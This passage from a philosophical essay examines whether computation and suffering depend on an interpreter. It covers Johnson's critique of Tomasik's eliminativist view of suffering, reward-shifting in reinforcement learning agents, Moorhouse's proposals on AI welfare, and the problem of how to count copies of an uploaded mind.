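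Searle asks who reads the brain's description of the scene, and the answer is then simply that other parts of the brain do. For example, the visual system's output guides a hand towards a cup. Dennett's series of ever stupider agents can end with a muscle contracting, which doesn't need a reader, although a 0 might.

If a device interprets whatever its behaviour depends on, interpreters become too common. Searle points out that the distance a nail travels depends on the blow of the hammer and the density of the wood, yet nobody thinks the nail computes the distance. By this definition, the nail interprets the hammer. Bishop and Nasuto would demand much more of an interpreter. They describe a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with rat neurons grown in a dish. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but Bishop and Nasuto saw no evidence that the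 system understood anything or that anything mattered to it. They think meaning requires an organism that maintains itself and whose own survival is at stake. They regard this as a basis for consciousness, but an eliminativist could adopt the requirement without the consciousness, since biologists can describe how an organism maintains itself without mentioning what it feels.

On this account, what a system computes is relative to a reader. Shagrir's gate can be an AND gate for one device and an OR gate for another. An eliminativist can end Hemmo and Shenker's regress of devices by describing them as volts and cans, but that description doesn't determine which algorithm the gate is "really" running. Her answer about the encrypted simulation may also change, because once the key is gone, nobody could build a practical device that responds to what the simulated person is thinking.

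### A pattern that nobody uses

Dennett's patterns don't require an actual interpreter. A tree that has fallen across a stream could bear a hiker's weight even if nobody ever crosses it. Similarly, knowing that a laptop is running a chess program would help anyone predict its next move, even if everyone who knew the rules had died. Searle himself says that people could use a chair-shaped rock as a chair, which is a fact about the rock whether or not anyone does.

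A betting machine could also use the chess program to place its bets, and it would win as often as a person who placed the same bets. This counts against an objection someone might raise, that only a conscious being can use a pattern because prediction is a mental act.

This reply is less relativist than the other two because it rules out the dog's brain in the wall, but it leaves open which possible users count. A pattern that saves a person hours of work may save a much faster predictor almost nothing, just as a trunk that holds a hiker may break under a lorry. The reply also leaves the ties that Dennett accepted between equally useful descriptions.

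### The same circle in theories of belief

Philosophers have made a parallel complaint about interpretivism, the view that to have a belief is to be interpretable as having it. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. For Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail. But interpreting someone seems to involve having beliefs about her, so the theory appears to explain belief in terms of belief. Illusionists should take this objection seriously, since their own theory relies on beliefs.

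Interpretivists usually start by distinguishing being interpretable from being interpreted. A castaway whom nobody ever meets can believe that the tide is rising, because an interpreter who watched him would attribute that belief to him. The view therefore doesn't require a series of actual interpreters, each interpreted by the next. But its definition of belief still mentions an interpreter's judgement, so it wouldn't explain belief to someone who had no idea what a belief was.

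Some philosophers accept the circle but consider it harmless. For example, the statement that red things are those that look red to normal people in daylight is informative, although it uses "red" twice. This defence may satisfy Davidson, who didn't think anyone could reduce talk of beliefs to talk of physics. It is less useful to an illusionist studying an octopus, because she needs a test that doesn't already assume she can recognise beliefs.

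Dennett's criterion for whether a system has beliefs can be applied without a conscious interpreter. A computer program could assign beliefs and desires to a dog, use them to predict where the dog will go next, and compare the prediction with a video. Counting its correct predictions doesn't require the program to believe anything. The program's designer had to know what a thirsty dog would sensibly do, but the designer of a thermometer also had to know something about heat, and we don't conclude that temperature depends on designers.

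Dennett also thought that a series of this kind could begin without a sharply defined first member. Mammals descend from reptile-like animals through so many small changes that no birth was clearly the first mammal's. The rule that every mammal has a mammal for a mother therefore doesn't imply that mammals either have always existed or never existed. Interpreting could have begun just as gradually, with animals that merely reacted to one another's movements.

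The circle is more serious for someone who thinks that beliefs and algorithms are both useful fictions. Schweizer compares computational states to the frictionless surfaces of mechanics, which don't exist but help physicists make predictions, and he reads Dennett as saying much the same about beliefs. But a physicist who uses this fiction has real beliefs about real surfaces. If her beliefs are fictions too, it is hard to say who is using the fiction. Schweizer can point to conscious states, which he considers real. A bare anti-realist who denies phenomenal facts can only say that some bodies make certain sounds and marks, and often find food or avoid danger as a result. She can say this consistently, but she is describing a regularity that holds whether or not anyone interprets it. If that regularity helps to predict what those bodies will do, it is what Dennett calls a real pattern.

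## Disagreement about suffering when no fact settles it

Even if a brain can run an algorithm without anyone to interpret it, an eliminativist still has to decide which algorithms count as suffering. In the 2017 critique that contains the popcorn example, *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (also titled *Against Functionalism*), Johnson argued that people who treat this as a decision will never settle their disagreements. Johnson admired the goal of the institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, but thought the theory of mind in Tomasik's essays was an obstacle to it.

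Institute staff replied in the comments that the theory was more Tomasik's than the group's. One said he had not been persuaded that suffering is impossible to define objectively, and that none of the three papers he was working on assumed it was. Another had the impression that most of the researchers leaned towards functionalism and eliminativism, but said the team had also included people who believed in qualia.

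### Caring about something nobody can define

Johnson objects that Tomasik treats suffering as too vague to define objectively, yet definite enough to be what we must reduce. To illustrate this, Johnson invents the word "gnireffus", which is "suffering" spelt backwards. If someone told us that gnireffus was the worst thing in the cosmos, but that no definition of it was better than any other and nobody could objectively tell where it occurred, we would hardly know what they wanted us to do. Johnson suspects that Tomasik's case seems clearer only because readers already believe that suffering is real.

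Johnson admits that the comparison is inexact, because nobody has seen gnireffus, whereas people agree about a great many examples of suffering. Max Daniel, the Institute's executive director, pointed out that "table" is also vague and that this troubles no one. Johnson answered that a word like "suffering" gets its meaning from the situations in which people ordinarily use it, and that the Institute wanted to apply it far outside them, to simulated brains and even video game characters. A commenter added that the vagueness of "table" would also be a problem if people seriously debated borderline cases. That seems right, since little depends on whether a boulder is a table, but a great deal may depend on whether a program suffers if a company is about to run a million copies of it.

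In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik answers the objection that we can't care about something we have helped to define. Moral anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, already thought that the badness of suffering was a projection by the person judging it. Eliminativism adds that suffering itself is partly a projection. But this gives people more to disagree about. Two anti-realists who both hate suffering may no longer be looking for the same thing if they define it differently.

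Tomasik also argues that a physical description can evoke empathy. When he reads his own list of what happens inside a suffocating fish, he thinks "those brain changes look really bad" and feels almost as much empathy as when he imagines its agony. He suggests that eliminativism may make people more careful. Someone who believes, like Descartes, that animals are unfeeling machines can ignore a dog's struggles during vivisection, whereas an eliminativist has to admit that its brain is full of aversive processing.

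The fish example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list mentions fear and a "terrible experience" alongside hormones and synapses, and those words may be the main reason it persuades. Tomasik concedes that he was already committed to reducing suffering and that the effect on other people is an open empirical question. He cites evidence from Anthony Jack and colleagues that people cannot fully engage in social and physical reasoning at the same time.

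In the comments under Johnson's post, Tomasik says that he would still focus on suffering if qualia were real. His concern comes from a visceral feeling that nothing else compares with extreme suffering, and he uses arguments afterwards to clarify what "suffering" means. He can therefore care about suffering without defining it, but he needs a definition to tell other people what to prevent, and Johnson's complaint still applies there.

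### Two functionalists and a pig

Johnson's next example is a disagreement between Tomasik and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also thinks minds are computations. Tomasik believes many animals suffer a great deal. Yudkowsky has said he is confident they don't, because they lack higher-order reasoning. Johnson thinks a theory of consciousness should settle such disputes in a principled way. If functionalists can't agree about dogs and monkeys, he sees no hope that they will agree about AI systems or aliens.

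Part of this dispute is factual. If Yudkowsky thinks that a brain must represent its own states to itself in order to suffer, neuroscientists can study whether a pig's brain does this, and they might change his mind. If they find that it doesn't, Tomasik can still say that the pig's alarm signals and efforts to escape are enough for suffering. Johnson is right about this remaining disagreement, because no further experiment would show that either man was wrong.

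In practice, realists can't settle such disagreements much more easily. Two dualists could agree about every cell in the pig and still disagree about whether it feels anything. A commenter under the post argued that panpsychism, physicalism and dualism don't settle which creatures are conscious either, and that at least 70 per cent of the work is empirical. But Johnson objects that Tomasik's view leaves no fact that could settle the matter even in principle. Each dualist can suspect that the other has missed something, but Tomasik and Yudkowsky can't once they both know everything about the pig.

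Another commenter observed that a functionalist needn't leave suffering vague, because a precise enough account of what suffering does would supply objective criteria for it. Johnson replied that suffering would first have to exist as something crisp and objective. This is true if the criteria have to be discovered, but people can also choose precise criteria. A legislature can make adulthood begin at exactly eighteen, though nothing special happens inside anyone on that birthday. The law gets everyone to apply the same standard, but it gives someone who preferred sixteen no reason to think she was mistaken.

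Tomasik dislikes sharp standards of this kind, and says in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that eliminativism puts all physical processes on roughly the same footing, which makes dividing lines less plausible. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a 2017 report on consciousness for the funder Open Philanthropy, called the result "pan-everythingism about everything". A member of the Institute's staff said that colleagues were also more sceptical about this part of Tomasik's view. Their scepticism seems justified, since the fact that all heaps of sand consist of grains doesn't oblige anyone to call a single grain a very small heap.

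Johnson had also asked Tomasik what makes one definition of consciousness better than another. Tomasik answered that we should look for agreement among our feelings of empathy, principles of non-discrimination and knowledge of cognitive science, as we do when we define justice. Johnson objected that views can converge on the truth only if there is one.

People can still come to agree for other reasons. If biologists found that injured insects lie awake and go over what happened to them, many people who had never thought about insects would begin to care about them. That agreement would come from the discovery and from sympathies that most of us share. People with different sympathies might not agree, and Tomasik couldn't say that they had overlooked what suffering really is.

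A member of the Institute's staff said that he would gladly leave it to smarter advisers to decide which computations count as suffering, using a procedure for reflection set in advance. This is sensible if the advisers would know more about brains than we do. But two reasonable procedures might give different answers, and then someone would have to choose between them.

Johnson also warns that three ideas could together justify anything: that suffering is what is bad, that we must eliminate badness from the universe, and that each of us defines suffering for ourselves. He adds that the Institute had always been thoughtful and cooperative. Much of the danger comes from the second idea, because a realist who was certain of a false theory of suffering could do just as much harm.

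### Which program runs and which programs matter

Johnson says that a computationalist has no clear answer to whether shaking a bag of popcorn tortured anyone, because the bag runs a torture program only under some mappings. He then concludes that it is "provably impossible" to work out which kinds of computation matter most. That doesn't follow, because it confuses relativism about which algorithm a system runs with relativism about which algorithms matter.

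In his essay at Reducing Suffering, Tomasik separates identifying a system's traits from deciding what emotions and moral value to attach to them. The first task affects the weights in his weighted average, and the second affects the values. Similarly, a teacher marking a sum may be unsure whether a pupil has written a 1 or a 7, and also unsure how many marks to give for a good method that leads to a wrong answer. Neater handwriting would show her what the pupil wrote, but she would still need a marking scheme to decide how many marks the method deserves.

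People can agree completely about which algorithm is running and disagree about whether it matters. An exchange in the comments under Johnson's post supplies an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. Tomasik imagines one agent that stays indoors because it is at a party, and another that stays in a cold room because it is even colder outside. We can give each a reward every second and add up the rewards over ten seconds:

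| | Reward per second inside | Reward per second outside | Total inside | Total outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 5 | 1 | 50 | 10 | Stays in |
| Cold room | −1 | −5 | −10 | −50 | Stays in |

Adding 6 to every reward in the cold room gives the rewards at the party. This change raises both totals by 60, so staying in is still better by 40 and the behaviour doesn't change. Tomasik concludes that we have no agreed way to tell from the numbers alone whether such a simple agent is having a good time.

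Suppose the designers publish the party program's code, and everyone agrees about every line of it and that the chip runs it. They could still disagree about whether the agent is happy. One person says that the agent is enjoying itself because its rewards are positive. Another measures happiness by the temporal-difference error, which is roughly how much better things turn out than the agent predicted. Once the agent has learnt what to expect, this error is zero, so by her standard the agent is neither happy nor unhappy. A commenter reported that the neuroscientist Peter Dayan thinks this error comes fairly close to what we mean by happiness and suffering. Tomasik thought that pleasure mattered more morally. Somebody who shares Yudkowsky's view of animals would say that such a simple program feels nothing.

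People who share all their values can also disagree about which program a system is running. Suppose two such people agree that a program called Agony is terrible and that one called Calm is harmless. Suppose too that an engineer could build a circuit from gates like Shagrir's that runs Agony with one threshold and Calm with the other. One person wants to switch the circuit off because it runs Agony under a legitimate mapping. The other counts only the threshold that the rest of the machine responds to, and with that threshold the program is Calm. Even someone who thought it an objective moral truth that agony is bad could be unable to settle the disagreement.

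We can decide which computations matter without knowing which physical systems run them, just as a judge can decide that fraud is worse than theft before knowing who committed either. If there were no facts about which systems run which algorithms, we could still make that decision but would have trouble applying it.

Tomasik answered this problem by saying that some interpretations are more natural than others. Johnson agreed, and urged the Institute to work out which ones. A commenter argued that most physical processes can reasonably be interpreted as only a very limited range of computations. Johnson doubted that anyone could state this precisely. In another comment, someone, probably Tomasik, granted that conditions strict enough to exclude the popcorn make the theory more arbitrary, but suggested that this may be minor compared with the arbitrariness in our values generally.

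The popcorn is a poor example for Johnson's purpose because it fails every serious condition philosophers have proposed. Better examples would be the circuit that runs both Agony and Calm, or the encrypted mind whose weight depends greatly on whether we count search time. In those cases, each competing interpretation has some support, and calling one more natural does little to settle the disagreement.

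### If pain has no felt badness

Someone who accepts everything so far can still ask why aversive processing should matter if there is nothing it is like to undergo it. The philosopher François Kammerer called this the normative challenge to illusionism in 2019. Most of us think a toothache is bad because of how it feels. An illusionist who agrees seems forced to conclude that toothaches aren't bad, since nothing has a phenomenal feel, and that dentists need not use anaesthetic. If she rejects that view, she has to explain why the feel never mattered and what makes a toothache bad instead.

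She could say that the toothache is bad because the patient wants it to stop. Patients on morphine sometimes report that a pain is still there but no longer bothers them, and we tend to think the drug has worked. Fin Moorhouse, whose essay *No ghost in the machine* defends a view close to illusionism, lists satisfied preferences as one of several possible substitutes for felt pleasure and pain. He thinks most of our moral attitudes came before any theory of consciousness, so they should largely survive without one. Kammerer later argued that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral importance, and that we should move towards an ethics that isn't based on sentience.

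Tomasik asks why, if a "pain particle" made experiences hurt, caring about that particle would be any less arbitrary than caring about certain movements of ordinary particles in a brain. Moorhouse extends the idea by imagining a creature wiser than any of us that seeks out pain qualia, delights in them and never regrets them. It would be strange to insist on rescuing the creature.

A realist will probably reply that such a creature is impossible, because nothing could feel like agony and be delightful. But then the feeling is not separate from the creature's reaction to it, which is what Chase's wife told him about the taste of coffee. If the realist says instead that the feeling could occur without aversion, she has to explain what would be bad about it. She can still say that anyone in severe pain knows what is bad about it. The illusionist has to explain that conviction as one more reaction,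 and many people will find this the hardest part of illusionism to accept.

Moorhouse admits that giving up felt value has a drawback. If pain and joy were amounts of a single real quantity, there would be a fact about whether sparing Bob five minutes of pain justified depriving Alice of an hour of joy. On his view, we have to weigh the two without a common scale. Realists may not have one either, since feelings could be real and still not share a common unit.

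### The welfare of AI systems

Moorhouse wrote his essay with AI systems in mind. He describes a natural research plan in which researchers find out which physical features go with conscious states, devise tests for the pleasant and unpleasant ones, and then reduce the unpleasant ones. He expects this plan, strictly speaking, to fail, because it assumes deep facts about which systems are conscious. Much of the work would still be useful, just as astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe made observations that their successors could use. But he would have researchers carefully specify the mental phenomena we care about and test for those, instead of looking for a way to detect suffering as such.

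He compares us to a man who loves quiet. In the city, loud sounds and disturbed listeners always go together, so the man has never had to ask which of them he minds. Then he learns that a volcano is about to erupt on an island with no people or animals. He knows everything relevant about the eruption but still has to decide whether it counts as the kind of noise he wanted to prevent. In people, wincing, wanting a pain to stop and complaining about it usually go together too. An AI system might do one of these without the others.

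Moorhouse is most excited by research on why thinking systems come to believe in a hard problem of consciousness. Ideally, researchers would remove all talk of consciousness, and anything close to it, from a language model's training text. If the model still came up with the hard problem, that would suggest that the belief arises from general features of thinking systems rather than a quirk of human brains. He accepts that removing all such text would be nearly impossible in practice.

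Such an experiment would help an illusionist find out which systems have the illusion, but not which systems matter morally. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik denies that a brain must judge an experience to be conscious for it to have moral weight. He thinks the judgement adds only a little reflection to processing that was already complex. If so, a system that never mentioned qualia could still deserve concern.

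Moorhouse also suggests that designers could, at least at first, build systems that are clearly tools or clearly persons. Schwitzgebel has proposed avoiding AI systems whose moral status is unclear, because however we treated them, we might be making a grave mistake. Moorhouse adds that the status of some systems could remain unclear even after we knew all the facts, because our laws and moral habits developed around beings who can't be duplicated or reset. He suggests an initial agreement that nobody may split a person-like system into a million copies or keep wiping its memory. This approach would postpone the hard choices without resolving them. Moorhouse notes that it could also fail if a company made a system look like a tool by training it not to talk about itself.

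### One upload in a blue room and two in a red one

Moorhouse's rule about copies assumes we know how to count them. Tomasik's essay at Reducing Suffering tests that assumption with an uploaded person who runs on one computer in a blue room and two in a red room, and can't see the colour of either room. All three computers start from the same state and receive the same input. She might reason that she is equally likely to be any of the three, so there is a two in three chance that her room is red.

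Tomasik thinks this reasoning ties "I" to a particular cluster of atoms. If "I" instead means the thoughts now occurring, they are occurring on all three computers, so it may be better to say that she is all three together. She then has no unknown location to assign a probability to. She should still bet on red. The copies don't diverge until the winnings arrive, and if each stakes £1 at even odds, betting on red wins £2 and loses £1 in total, while betting on blue does the reverse.

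The copies found in the walls through contrived mappings won't place her bet, because those mappings fail at the next step. Somebody could repair a mapping afterwards so that the wall also places a bet and wins, whichever colour she picked. If she cared about those copies as much as the others, her choice would hardly matter. Tomasik compares them with Boltzmann brains, which form when particles happen to come together as a brain, and which fall apart almost instantly. He says you should act as if you weren't one, because a brain that is about to dissolve can't carry out a decision.

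That gives her a reason to ignore the walls when she bets, but the number of copies can be unclear even among the computers. Suppose the red room contains a single machine that runs her program on two circuits and compares the results to catch errors. There are two copies of her in the red room if we map each circuit separately, but only one if we treat the pair as one system with one state. Aaronson asks a similar question about a computer that simulates your brain three times and takes a majority vote.

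The bank's rules determine what to count for the bet. If each circuit has its own account, she should bet on red as before. If the machine has one account, a bet on either colour wins £1 in one room and loses £1 in the other, so her choice makes no difference.

But suppose she is in pain and a technician can stop the program in only one of the rooms. He has no bank to tell him whether to count circuits or machines. If he counts circuits, he should go to the red room, and if he counts machines, he has no reason to prefer either. Someone who believes in phenomenal facts will say that there is a correct number of sufferers in the red room, even if nobody can find out what it is. On Tomasik's view there is no such number. The technician can give the walls almost no weight because their mappings are so contrived, but both ways of describing the machine are short and natural. He has to decide for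 himself whether a second circuit that does exactly what the first one does makes her pain twice as bad.
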